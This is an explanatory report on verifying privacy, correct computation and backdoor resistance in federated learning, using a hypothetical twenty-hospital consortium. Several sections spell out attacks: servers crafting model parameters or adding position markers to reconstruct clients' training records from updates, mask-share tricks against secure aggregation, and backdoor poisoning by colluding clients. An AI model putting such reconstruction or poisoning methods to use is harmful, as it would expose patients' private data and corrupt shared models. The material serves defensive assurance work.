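# Assurance of federated learning: verifying privacy, computation and backdoor resistance

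## What federated learning is and what there is to assure

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several holders keep to themselves. Each holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called its update. A server, or aggregator, combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it with phones in mind, where a keyboard model learns best from what people actually type, including passwords and private messages. Hospitals have since used the method, for instance to train models on brain tumours when no single site had enough cases.

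Keeping the records with the clients does not guarantee privacy or a correct model. McMahan and colleagues themselves pointed out that in a simple model built on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. In their joint *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the Spanish Data Protection Agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor (AEPD and EDPS, 2025) warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous data. The server could also combine the updates incorrectly, by accident or on purpose, and a client could send an update designed to make the model misbehave. Anyone who signs off such a system needs evidence about each of these risks.

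### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. The server selects clients. The clients download the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to compute an update. The server collects and combines the updates, then applies the result to the shared model. Rounds repeat until the engineer in charge stops the training.

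The usual rule for combining updates is federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe as the most employed aggregation algorithm. Write $w_t$ for the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of selected clients, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ for the total over the selected clients. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$, trains locally, and ends at $w_{t+1}^k$. Then

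$$\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

Averaging the local models themselves gives the same result, because the weights in the average add up to one. Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three clients train it.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Value after local training | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
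| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.010 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.030 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.030 |

The weighted updates sum to +0.010, so the new shared value is 0.51.

The same table shows how easily one client can distort the average. If client A sends +10 instead of +0.10, the shared value jumps to 1.50, although A holds only a tenth of the data. Client A could also lie about how many examples it has, which the server cannot check in the plain scheme because it never receives the data. Claiming 9,100 examples instead of 100 would raise A's weight from 0.1 to 0.91.

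An update usually combines many local training steps. A client with 1,000 records that makes five passes over them in batches of 50 takes 100 steps, and the server receives only the end result. If the client takes just one step on all its local data, the update is the gradient (the direction in which the parameters should move) scaled by the learning rate, which is why much of the literature uses the two terms almost interchangeably.

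### A few institutions or millions of devices

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or sensors, possibly billions of them. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, and 5% or more of those are expected to drop out. Each device will probably take part only once in a training task. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them. Each has a known identity, is almost always available, and normally takes part in every round.

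The difference strongly affects the risk from poisoning, the corruption of local data or updates to damage or steer the model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found that idealised experiments often overstate this risk, in part because they let attackers join whenever they like. If the server draws 10% of the clients at random each round, a given client has one chance in 100,000 of taking part in five rounds running. But the study concerns the cross-device setting, and a federation whose members all take part in every round lacks that protection. Avent and colleagues expect that a single hostile client may be insignificant among devices but would have an enormous impact among institutions. Institutions, however, can be identified, bound by contract and audited on site.

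From here on, we use a cross-silo example in which twenty hospitals train a diagnostic model with one million parameters over 50 rounds. All the hospitals take part in every round and count equally whatever their size, so they have no incentive to exaggerate it. A contractor runs the server. The hospitals accept that attackers may compromise up to two of them. Each hospital accounts for 5% of every average, so two compromised hospitals would account for 10%. Over the whole run the contractor handles 1,000 updates, or a billion numbers (about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each), and any check on the updates has to be practical at that volume.

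The hospitals would still have work to do if they used an off-the-shelf platform. Chen and colleagues tabulated 14 platforms. All support federated averaging and list at least one privacy technique, but 11 list no security guarantee. The other three list aggregation rules meant to resist poisoned updates.

### Who may be hostile, and to what

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn from whatever it receives. A malicious server may deviate from the protocol in any way. It can leave a hospital out of the average or substitute its own model. It can also send different parameters to different clients and infer things about their data from how they respond, which *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) aims to detect. A malicious client can train on falsified records, or skip training and send arbitrary numbers as its update. Even a client that follows the protocol can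 try to learn from the shared model, which it receives in every round.

Colluding parties pool what they see and coordinate what they send. Suppose the hospitals use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any single one. A contractor colluding with two hospitals can subtract their updates from the total and learn the sum of the other 18. If it colluded with 19 hospitals, it would learn the last one's update, so it makes sense that *Setup Once, Secure Always* requires at least two clients to stay honest.

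Published designs differ widely in how much of this they assume, and some of the reasons they give do not apply to the hospitals. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) assumes all clients are honest, on the grounds that organisations under privacy regulation have little incentive to cheat. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the server. Its main threat model allows clients to collude but not the server, because large regulated organisations tend to run the servers. Only an appendix relaxes this assumption.

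Regulation may well discourage a hospital's management from cheating, but it does nothing about an intruder with a stolen password. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), written for banks and hospitals, has a more fitting threat model. It counts local faults and compromised machines among the causes of corrupted updates, and treats corrupt clients and a curious server as simultaneous threats, but it still assumes that the server follows the protocol. *PRoVeFL* (2026) drops that assumption and allows for collusion between malicious clients and servers, but it needs at least two servers, one of them honest. The hospitals have a single contractor, so they would have to hire a second, independent operator to use it.

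Three properties are at stake, and each adversary threatens them differently.

| | Privacy of the records | Correct computation | Backdoor resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Searches updates for traces of patients | No threat | No threat |
| Malicious server | Also sends crafted models to extract more | Alters, omits or reweights updates | Can write a backdoor straight into the model |
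| Malicious clients | Study the shared model round by round | Send updates that the agreed training did not produce | Poison their data or their updates |
| Colluding parties | Subtract known updates from a sum | Server can accept its accomplices' false updates | Coordinate updates so that each looks ordinary |

A backdoor here means hidden behaviour that a chosen input pattern, the trigger, sets off while ordinary accuracy stays normal.

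A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) hides each institution's update and lets the institutions check the aggregate, but explicitly claims no protection against poisoning, backdoors or inference from the final model. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, by Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), the server must prove that it filtered and averaged the updates properly, but it sees every update unencrypted. Lesaignoux and colleagues add that solutions to the separate problems cannot, in general, simply be combined. Filters for poisoned updates often rely on sorting and comparison, which take a lot of computation when the values have to stay hidden.

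### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware

A commitment, one of three technical devices that recur in the checks, is a value that a party publishes to fix a secret number without revealing it. The party can later open the commitment to reveal the number, but cannot open it to a different number. A hospital that commits to its update before the average appears therefore cannot swap the update afterwards.

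A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret values is true and reveals nothing else about them. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, and a prover whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of doing so. The contractor could use such a proof to show that the new model is the average of the 20 committed updates without disclosing any of them to the other hospitals.

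Attested hardware is a processor with a protected region, called an enclave, that shields running code from the machine's administrator. The hardware also signs a statement identifying that code. Before they send anything, the hospitals can compare the statement with the program they agreed on. They still have to check that the program does what they want. Avent and colleagues also caution that it is hard to rule out leaks through side channels, such as patterns of memory access.

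### Four kinds of evidence

Vendors and researchers may describe different things as "verified". A mathematical proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, including runs under attacks nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy, a bound on how much one person's or client's data can change the distribution of what training produces, rests on such proofs. But the proofs apply to the algorithm as written, and Avent and colleagues call privacy and security protocols notoriously difficult to implement correctly, so a reviewer must check separately whether the program matches the algorithm.

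A cryptographic check of one run gives evidence about what happened in that run. If the hospitals verify a proof for round 17, they know that the contractor computed that round's average by the agreed rule, but they have to check round 18 separately. The check does not show whether the rule was a good one or the inputs were honest, so a round that includes a poisoned update still passes if the average is computed correctly.

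A statistical test generalises from a sample with a stated margin of error. If the model reads 300 held-out scans without a mistake, the hospitals can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would read all 300 correctly only about one time in twenty ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). This bound applies to scans from the same source as the sample, but not to a scan that an attacker has picked or altered.

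A failed attack is the hardest evidence to interpret, because it may mean that the system is sound or only that the tester made little effort or knew nothing about the defence. Avent and colleagues describe the common practice of simulating an attack on a substitute dataset, which indicates the real exposure only if the substitute resembles the real data. In 2019, they thought researchers had barely explored when a failed attack rules out stronger ones. Successful attacks can also mislead if the tester gives the attacker powers that no real attacker would have, as the work of Chen and colleagues suggests. A report of an attack is of little use unless it states what the attacker knew, how many clients it controlled and how many rounds it took part in.

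### What the hospitals want to claim

The consortium would like to make these claims to its patients and regulators.

- Privacy during training: the contractor cannot reconstruct a patient's record from anything it receives in the 50 rounds, even if two hospitals help it.
- Privacy of the model: nobody who holds the shared model, in any round or at the end, can tell with confidence whether a given patient's record was in the training data.
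- Correct training: every hospital ran the agreed program on its own records, starting from the same shared model.
- Correct averaging: in each round the contractor averaged all 20 updates with equal weight and sent every hospital the same result.
- Backdoor resistance: two compromised hospitals, working together through all 50 rounds, cannot plant a backdoor in the model.

Two of these claims need careful wording. A hospital can run the agreed program faithfully on records that an intruder has falsified, so the claim of correct training must not imply that the data are accurate. If the consortium adopts a filter that discards suspicious updates, the contractor will no longer average all 20, so the claim of correct averaging must also describe the filter.

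## How overviews of trustworthy AI group the three concerns

General overviews of trustworthy AI tend to treat federated learning as a way to protect privacy, and to cover hostile clients and the checking of computations under other headings. *An Overview of Trustworthy AI* (Picek and co-authors, IEEE JETCAS, 2024) lists four fields in its subtitle: the protection of intellectual property, privacy-preserving federated learning, security verification, and the safety alignment of generative AI. Verification is separate from federated learning here, but "security verification" might mean checking a trained network, a computation or a protocol, and good evidence for one of these may not apply to the others.

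### Federated learning as a privacy measure

*Trustworthy AI* (2021) covers federated learning in its section on privacy protection, and mentions several ways to support a claim of privacy. Developers can publish their source code, as the developers of the federated learning packages FATE and PySyft do. A company can write the impact assessment that European data protection law requires for risky processing. Researchers can also prove mathematically that a method protects privacy. These kinds of evidence vary greatly in strength. For example, if the contractor's software is open source, the hospitals can read the code, but they cannot tell from it whether the contractor's machine is running that code.

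*Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) presents federated learning as a way to avoid the risks of transmitting data and storing them centrally, because models train on users' devices. This is true of the raw records, but not of whatever information the model updates carry. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) distinguishes more carefully between two kinds of protection. Federated learning keeps raw data away from whoever trains the model, while differential privacy limits what the model's users can extract from it. The hospitals' two privacy claims differ in roughly the same way. The 2020 report also warned that the field lacked standards for evaluating such techniques, and that a typical AI developer lacked the skills to implement them.

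Overviews of distributed learning devote more space to hostile clients. *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (2024) divides trustworthiness into intellectual property, privacy, and Byzantine robustness (resistance to participants that behave arbitrarily or maliciously). *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (Wei and Liu, 2024) divides it into robustness, privacy, and fairness. *Trustworthy Federated Learning* sorts threats by system layer, from infrastructure through algorithms to user services.

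None of these schemes has a separate heading for correct computation. Watermarking is a technique for protecting intellectual property, though it can look like a check on computation. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a model's owner, so it would help the hospitals prove that a stolen model is theirs, but not that the contractor averaged their updates correctly.

### The European Commission's seven requirements

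*Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) maps the problems of federated learning onto the European Commission's ethics guidelines. The guidelines have seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Poisoning falls under technical robustness, and attacks that infer or reconstruct clients' data fall under privacy. Checks on the computation fall mostly under accountability, where the paper defines auditability as a member's ability to verify that the others have played their assigned roles in training.

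But parts of this concern appear elsewhere in the scheme. Free riders, clients that take the shared model without training on any data of their own, appear under robustness. Zero-knowledge proofs appear under transparency, as a way to document where data came from, and under accountability. If the hospitals gave each requirement to a separate team, three teams would each be responsible for part of the claim that every hospital ran the agreed training. One team's check might also undermine another's work, because some methods for catching free riders run inference attacks on the clients, which Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues warn may compromise privacy.

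For audits, the overviews list zero-knowledge proofs, attested hardware and blockchains (shared ledgers whose past entries are very hard to alter), and report that researchers currently favour blockchains. A blockchain would stop the contractor from quietly rewriting its record of round 17, but the recorded average could have been wrong from the start, so someone would still have to recompute it or verify a proof that it was computed correctly.

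Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues sort the research on each problem into what is done, what is under way and what remains to do. "Done" means only that researchers have addressed the issue. Under poisoning, for example, the work done includes robust aggregation, which uses rules such as the median to limit the effect of outlying updates. But the same entry describes attacks and defences as continually adapting to each other, and it still lists efficient defences as work to do. A reviewer therefore cannot cite this classification as evidence that any particular system is safe.

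The open problems are more useful to a reviewer. They include how to validate that a federated system implements differential privacy correctly, how to measure the system's exposure to different attacks, and how to protect against poisoning and inference attacks at the same time.

### What the security surveys cover

The two main categories in Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues' survey are security-enhancing methods, which counter poisoning and other malicious behaviour, and privacy-preserving methods, which include differential privacy and secure aggregation. In a table comparing their survey with 15 earlier ones, they credit five of the earlier surveys with full coverage of attacks and defences for both security and privacy, but only one of them with a full taxonomy of both. The table therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that only one of the 16 surveys attempts to cover both.

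*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, has a similar table with starker results. It grades 15 earlier surveys on whether their coverage of six topics is substantial, partial or limited. It rates eight as substantial on attacks and defences and two as substantial on privacy and protected computation, but none on both. All three surveys devoted to backdoors get the lowest grade for privacy and protected computation. Their readers would find little about how to detect a backdoor when secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

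Both tables warrant some caution, because the authors chose the columns and gave their own surveys full marks in every one. Dang and colleagues also say that their grades reflect relative emphasis and do not record every topic a survey mentions.

Neither table has a column for whether the parties computed what they claimed. The closest is Dang and colleagues' "protected computation", which includes attested hardware, homomorphic encryption (arithmetic on encrypted numbers) and secure multiparty computation (joint calculation on inputs that each party keeps secret). The two cryptographic methods mainly hide the inputs, and as Dang and colleagues point out, encrypting an update does not ensure that its contents are sound.

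Their advice on what to report is the most specific in these overviews. Backdoor studies should report accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Privacy studies should report the attacker's success and any accuracy lost because of the defence. Tests of robust aggregation should vary the fraction of malicious clients and how much the clients' data differ, and show where the defence fails.

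Dang and colleagues' list of measures for healthcare includes diagnostic performance, the privacy parameters epsilon and delta, differences between sites, attack success rate and running costs. The hospitals could report every measure on the list without showing that the contractor included all 20 updates. To show that, they would need the audit logs, signed model checkpoints and records of which clients and aggregation rules contributed to a release, which Dang and colleagues recommend separately.

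### FederatedTrust and what a single score hides

*FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) tries to turn an overview of trustworthy AI into a numerical score. It defines six pillars: privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability, and federation, which covers how the system manages clients and combines their models. Its taxonomy contains more than 30 metrics, of which the prototype computes 20.

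The software converts each metric to a value between 0 and 1. It then averages the metrics within each subgroup, the subgroups within each pillar, and finally the six pillars. Users can change the weights. The privacy pillar, for instance, has three subgroups with one metric each, so by default

$$P_{\text{privacy}} = \frac{d + u + r}{3}.$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the documentation states that the project uses differential privacy and 0 otherwise, $u$ measures how uncertain an attacker would be about which client to target, and $r$ scores the remaining privacy risk based on epsilon.

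Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues ran five experiments. They trained a classifier of handwritten characters in the first three and a detector of malicious traffic from internet-connected devices in the last two.

| Experiment | Clients | Epsilon | Privacy pillar | Certified-robustness metric | Robustness pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (characters) | 10 | no differential privacy | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
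| 2 (characters) | 50 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 3 (characters) | 100 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 (traffic) | 9 | no differential privacy | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 5 (traffic) | 9 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The privacy score more than doubled in the second experiment, although the privacy guarantee was extremely weak. An epsilon of 20 allows one record to make a given result up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this epsilon was too large to be effective, and the risk metric $r$ stayed at zero. The score rose by 0.33 because $d$, which counts for a third of it, went from 0 to 1, in effect rewarding the system for declaring that it used differential privacy.

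Averaging can also hide a decline in one metric. Between the second and third experiments, the certified-robustness metric fell from 0.19 to 0.05, yet the robustness pillar's score rose slightly, mainly because the pillar also includes a metric that rises with the number of clients. This client-count metric is zero for ten clients and reaches 1 at a million, so the 20 hospitals would score close to zero on it, even though they are identifiable institutions under contract.

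The overall scores are even harder to interpret. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues report 0.56 for both of the first two experiments. But between the first and the second, privacy, fairness and explainability rose by 0.33, 0.22 and 0.08, while robustness fell by only 0.03. The federation pillar did not change, and they kept the project specifications, data and participants the same, which should have held accountability roughly steady. The average of the six pillars should then have risen by 0.10, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong, which readers could not tell from the overall scores alone.

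Across the last two experiments, the overall score rose from 0.57 to 0.68 while accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.98. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues simultaneously changed the averaging rule, the privacy setting, the client selection rate, the balance of the data and the size of the network. Replacing the average with a median, a common defence against poisoned updates, helped raise the federation pillar's score from 0.92 to 0.94, which adds about 0.003 to the overall score. Declaring differential privacy adds about 0.056, regardless of the value of epsilon.

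Of the three concerns in the hospitals' case, the prototype directly measures only privacy. The design assumes correct computation by treating the server, which calculates 17 of the 20 metrics, as honest. The prototype also omits the metrics for poisoning defences and for resistance to simulated attacks. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues explain that the underlying software does not document such defences, that the possible attacks are too many and too complex, and that certified robustness could fill the gap. But their metric for certified robustness estimates how much an input must change before the model's prediction changes. It does not test what happens when a client poisons the training, and none of the other metrics detects backdoor triggers.

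The hospitals would do better to set a separate minimum for each claim, because good documentation cannot compensate for a planted backdoor.

### Three meanings of security verification

Verifying a trained network means checking whether the finished model has a stated property. For example, an analyst might prove that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the diagnosis for a particular scan. The result depends only on the model's parameters, so it would be the same if the contractor had ignored the hospitals' updates and copied the model from somewhere else. It also covers only the changes the analyst specified, so a trigger that alters the scan more could still work.

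Verifying a computation means checking how the parties produced a result. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI using confidential federated learning*, argue that the original designs sacrificed transparency and accountability to achieve security and privacy. They add attested hardware and commitments to provide transparency and accountability as well. With such a system, the hospitals could check that the contractor ran the agreed code, including a step that adds a set amount of random noise in each round. This check would not show that the noise was enough to give patients the privacy they were promised.

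Verifying a protocol or privacy guarantee means proving that a design has its claimed property. A proof might show that a given amount of noise keeps epsilon below a stated value for 50 rounds of training. If the contractor runs 80 rounds, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover the training that took place. The hospitals therefore also need to check the computation.

The table below matches the hospitals' claims, and one further property of the finished model, to the main methods of verification.

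| Property | Available verification methods | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor cannot reconstruct records from what it receives | Security proof for secure aggregation | Mathematical proof about the protocol |
| | Gradient inversion, an attempt to rebuild training data from updates | Failed attack |
| Holders of the model cannot tell whether a patient's record was in the training data | Calculation of epsilon and delta over all rounds | Mathematical proof about the algorithm |
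| | Privacy audit, an attack run on purpose to estimate the true epsilon | Statistical test |
| Every hospital ran the agreed training | Zero-knowledge proof of training | Cryptographic check of one run |
| | Attested hardware at each hospital | Signed statement about one run, which relies on trust in the hardware |
| The contractor averaged all updates correctly | Commitments with a zero-knowledge proof of the average | Cryptographic check of one round |
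| | Attested hardware at the contractor | Signed statement about one run, which relies on trust in the hardware |
| | Ledger of updates and averages | Record that someone must still check |
| Two compromised hospitals cannot plant a backdoor | Simulated attacks by a tester who knows the defence | Failed attack |
| | Certified robustness against poisoning | Mathematical proof up to a stated amount of poisoning |
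| The finished model contains no backdoor | Search for triggers | Failed search |
| | Verification of the trained network | Mathematical proof for stated inputs and changes only |

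## Checking what model updates reveal about the data

The hospitals' first claim is that the contractor cannot reconstruct a patient's record from anything it receives. The obvious test is to attempt gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from an update. Analytic attacks solve for the record with algebra, while optimisation attacks search for data that would have produced the same update.

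### Recovering a record by division

Many networks contain fully connected layers, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, adds a number called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. Suppose such a neuron in the first layer is active for a single training record $x$. The gradients of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the neuron's weights $W$ and bias $b$ are

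$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \delta\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ measures how strongly the loss responds to the neuron's output. If the record is (2, 5) and the bias gradient is 0.3, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5). The server receives both gradients, and dividing the weight gradient by 0.3 returns (2, 5) exactly.

A batch of several records makes this harder, because their gradients are added together. Suppose a second record, (4, 1), has a bias gradient of 0.1. The weight gradients then sum to (1.0, 1.6) and the bias gradients to 0.4, so dividing gives (2.5, 4), which is neither patient's record.

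*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious server can separate the records by choosing the model's parameters. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so that each neuron responds to the records above a different threshold. Subtracting one neuron's rescaled gradient from its neighbour's leaves only the records between their thresholds, and if only one record lies there, division recovers it. In later rounds, the server splits the occupied intervals more finely.

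The server can also check whether an interval holds only one record. It redraws the last layer's weights in each round, which changes every record's $\delta$. If (2, 5) is alone and its $\delta$ changes from 0.3 to 0.2, the weight gradient changes from (0.6, 1.5) to (0.4, 1.0) but keeps the same direction. If (4, 1) is also in the interval and its $\delta$ changes from 0.1 to 0.3, the total gradient changes from (1.0, 1.6) to (1.6, 1.3), so its direction changes. Diana and colleagues prove that a general version of this test is correct with probability 1 if the records in the interval are linearly independent and some technical conditions hold.

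They tried the attack on a client with 2,048 Californian census records, which trained a three-layer network to predict income and sent the gradient from a single step on all its data. The attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and verified them all by round 12. The group's earlier attack took 20 rounds, even when tuned with knowledge that a real attacker would lack. After four rounds, the earlier attack had found nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart. Being able to verify records matters particularly for tables of numbers, because people can often spot errors in a reconstructed face but not an incorrect age or income that looks plausible.

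The attack relies on clients training whatever model they receive. A hospital that inspected the model would find 1,000 neurons with identical weights, and the model would presumably make poor diagnoses. The attack also worked on small photographs, but Diana and colleagues tested it only on fully connected networks and left more complex architectures to future work.

### Searching for data that match the update

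Optimisation attacks start with a random or generated guess, compute the gradient it would produce, compare this with the observed gradient $g$, and adjust the guess to reduce the difference. They repeat this thousands of times. In general form, the attacker solves

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; D\big(\nabla_w \ell(w; x', y'),\, g\big) + \lambda R(x') .$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $x'$ for the guess and $y'$ for its label. $R$ penalises implausible guesses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The mismatch $D$ can be the squared distance between the gradients or one minus their cosine similarity, which compares only their directions. Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, give both versions.

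A guess can match the gradient closely and still be wrong. If the neuron in the earlier example had no bias, its gradient of (0.6, 1.5) could come from the record (2, 5) with $\delta = 0.3$ or from (1, 2.5) with $\delta = 0.6$. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) calls such false matches pseudo-solutions and rules some out by requiring the guess to obey known facts about the data, such as the possible range of a reward.

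False matches become more common when clients send less information. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune large models, freezes the original parameters and trains only small added matrices. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) studies LoRA in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Fully fine-tuning the model exposes about 21 million gradient values, while LoRA at the setting the paper mostly uses exposes about 3.5 million. Existing attacks often put the patches in the wrong order.

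In Badiya and colleagues' attack, the server adds trainable position markers to every layer before training begins. The gradients of these markers carry information about where each image patch belongs. The attack also uses an image generator, trained on similar pictures, to keep the reconstructions realistic. They attacked ten clients three times each, with one 32-by-32-pixel image per update. The markers raised the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely the reconstruction matches the original, from 15.77 to 25.91 decibels. Typical pixel error therefore fell from about 16% of the brightness range to about 5%.

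They describe this server as honest-but-curious because it follows the protocol after choosing the architecture. That description seems generous, since the server chose the architecture to make the attack easier. The clients would have no obvious reason to object, because the model's accuracy was 97.8% with the markers and 97.7% without them.

The risk looks smaller when the server does not shape the model. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that image reconstruction by optimisation "appears improbable" in modern configurations with an honest-but-curious server, even with one image per batch. The poor reconstructions that Badiya and colleagues obtained without the markers fit this conclusion. The hospitals should therefore pay particular attention to who chooses the architecture and parameters.

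### How batch size, local steps and the architecture change the risk

Larger batches generally make inversion harder because each gradient mixes more records. With the position markers, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 25.91 decibels for one image to 20.97 for four, 13.71 for 16 and 11.83 for 32.

More local steps also tend to protect the client's data, because the parameters change at each step and the server sees only the overall change. Diana and colleagues tested this with a client that held 1,024 records. The table shows the average number of records their attack recovered correctly after 30 rounds, with the number of local steps per round in brackets.

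| Passes over the data | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 (8) | 803 (4) | 804 (2) |
| 2 | 419 (16) | 647 (8) | 863 (4) |
| 3 | 324 (24) | 521 (12) | 761 (6) |
| 5 | 259 (40) | 403 (20) | 547 (10) |

Larger batches helped the attacker here, because the client took fewer steps to get through its data. Even after 40 steps, the attack recovered a quarter of the records. But its verification became less reliable, and between 3% and 20% of the records it returned were false.

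A hospital that took 100 local steps per round would be taking far more than this experiment tested. Recovery would probably be even lower, especially if the hospital used a higher learning rate than the test's 0.0001. However, the server normally sends out the training program along with the model. A malicious contractor could ask for one step on all the data, so the hospitals would need to fix the batch size and number of steps themselves.

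Keeping these settings secret would help less than fixing them. An attacker who knows the settings can imitate the client's local training. Badiya and colleagues found that doing this improved their reconstructions by 2.3 to 2.8 decibels compared with imitating a single step.

The attacker also needs the model in order to compute the gradient a guess would produce. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, propose that each client keep part of its model private and share only a network that helps generate the rest. Each client then ends up with its own model, but the hospitals want a common one, which their contractor distributes.

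### Secure aggregation

The hospitals could hide individual updates from the contractor instead of making them harder to invert. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google published the best-known protocol for this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

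Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 9 and 4, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 82, and B and C share 15.

| Client | Value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37 +82 | 24 |
| B | 9 | −37 +15 | 87 |
| C | 4 | −82 −15 | 7 |

The server receives 24, 87 and 7, which add up to 118, or 18 modulo 100, the sum of the true values. It cannot work out A's true value from the 24 alone, because some combination of masks would turn any value from 0 to 99 into 24. Real systems use a much larger modulus, so that the sum of the updates cannot exceed it.

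A model with a million parameters needs a million masks per pair of clients. Each pair can generate these masks from a shared seed instead of sending them to each other. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes how two clients obtain the seed through a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a way to agree on a secret over a public channel. Both clients then feed the seed into the same pseudorandom number generator.

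If C drops out before sending its value, its masks no longer cancel. The server has only 24 and 87, which add up to 11 modulo 100, but A and B's true sum is 14. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret into shares at the start and gives one to every other client. Rebuilding the secret takes a minimum number of shares, called the threshold, and fewer shares reveal nothing about it. The surviving clients send their shares of C's secret to the server, which rebuilds the secret, computes the leftover masks, 82 and 15, and subtracts them to get 14.

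But C may only have been slow. If its masked value of 7 arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server can remove them and read C's true value of 4. *SAFELearning* (2021) explains that each client can prevent this by adding a second, private mask and distributing shares of that too. The server should receive shares of the private masks for clients that finished and of the pairwise masks for clients that dropped out, but never both for the same client.

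*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that this safeguard assumes an honest server that tells every client the same thing about who dropped out. A malicious contractor could tell some hospitals that C had finished and others that C had dropped out, and so collect both kinds of share. The 2017 protocol includes a consistency check in which clients confirm the list of survivors, but the threshold must be high enough that two groups cannot confirm different lists.

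If two of the 20 hospitals are compromised, the contractor gets both kinds of share from those two and one kind from each of the other 18. With a threshold of 11, it needs nine more shares of each kind, and the other 18 hospitals provide exactly enough. The hospitals therefore need a threshold of at least 12, which still allows eight of them to drop out. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describes a threshold of half the clients, which would be only ten here.

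### What the contractor can still learn

Secure aggregation does not protect the sum itself. Badiya and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from the sum of four clients' updates, and scored the results by structural similarity, where a perfect copy scores 1. With one image per client, the reconstructions scored 0.59, close to the 0.63 for a single client's batch of four. With four images per client, they scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 for a single client's batch of 16. In these tests, summing over clients protected the images about as well as putting the same number of images in one client's batch.

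The algebra that Diana and colleagues use also applies to sums. If the contractor sent the same crafted model to all 20 hospitals, it could in principle isolate a patient's record in the total, although it would not know which hospital the patient attended. Diana and colleagues did not test this. Secure aggregation rounds the updates to whole numbers, which might disrupt an attack that needs high numerical precision. The hospitals would need a further measure, such as differential privacy, to limit what the sum reveals about any one patient.

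Small groups offer little protection, particularly once colluding members have subtracted their own updates, but large groups do not always help either. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, its update may be the only one that changes certain parameters, and these changes would be visible in a sum over any number of hospitals.

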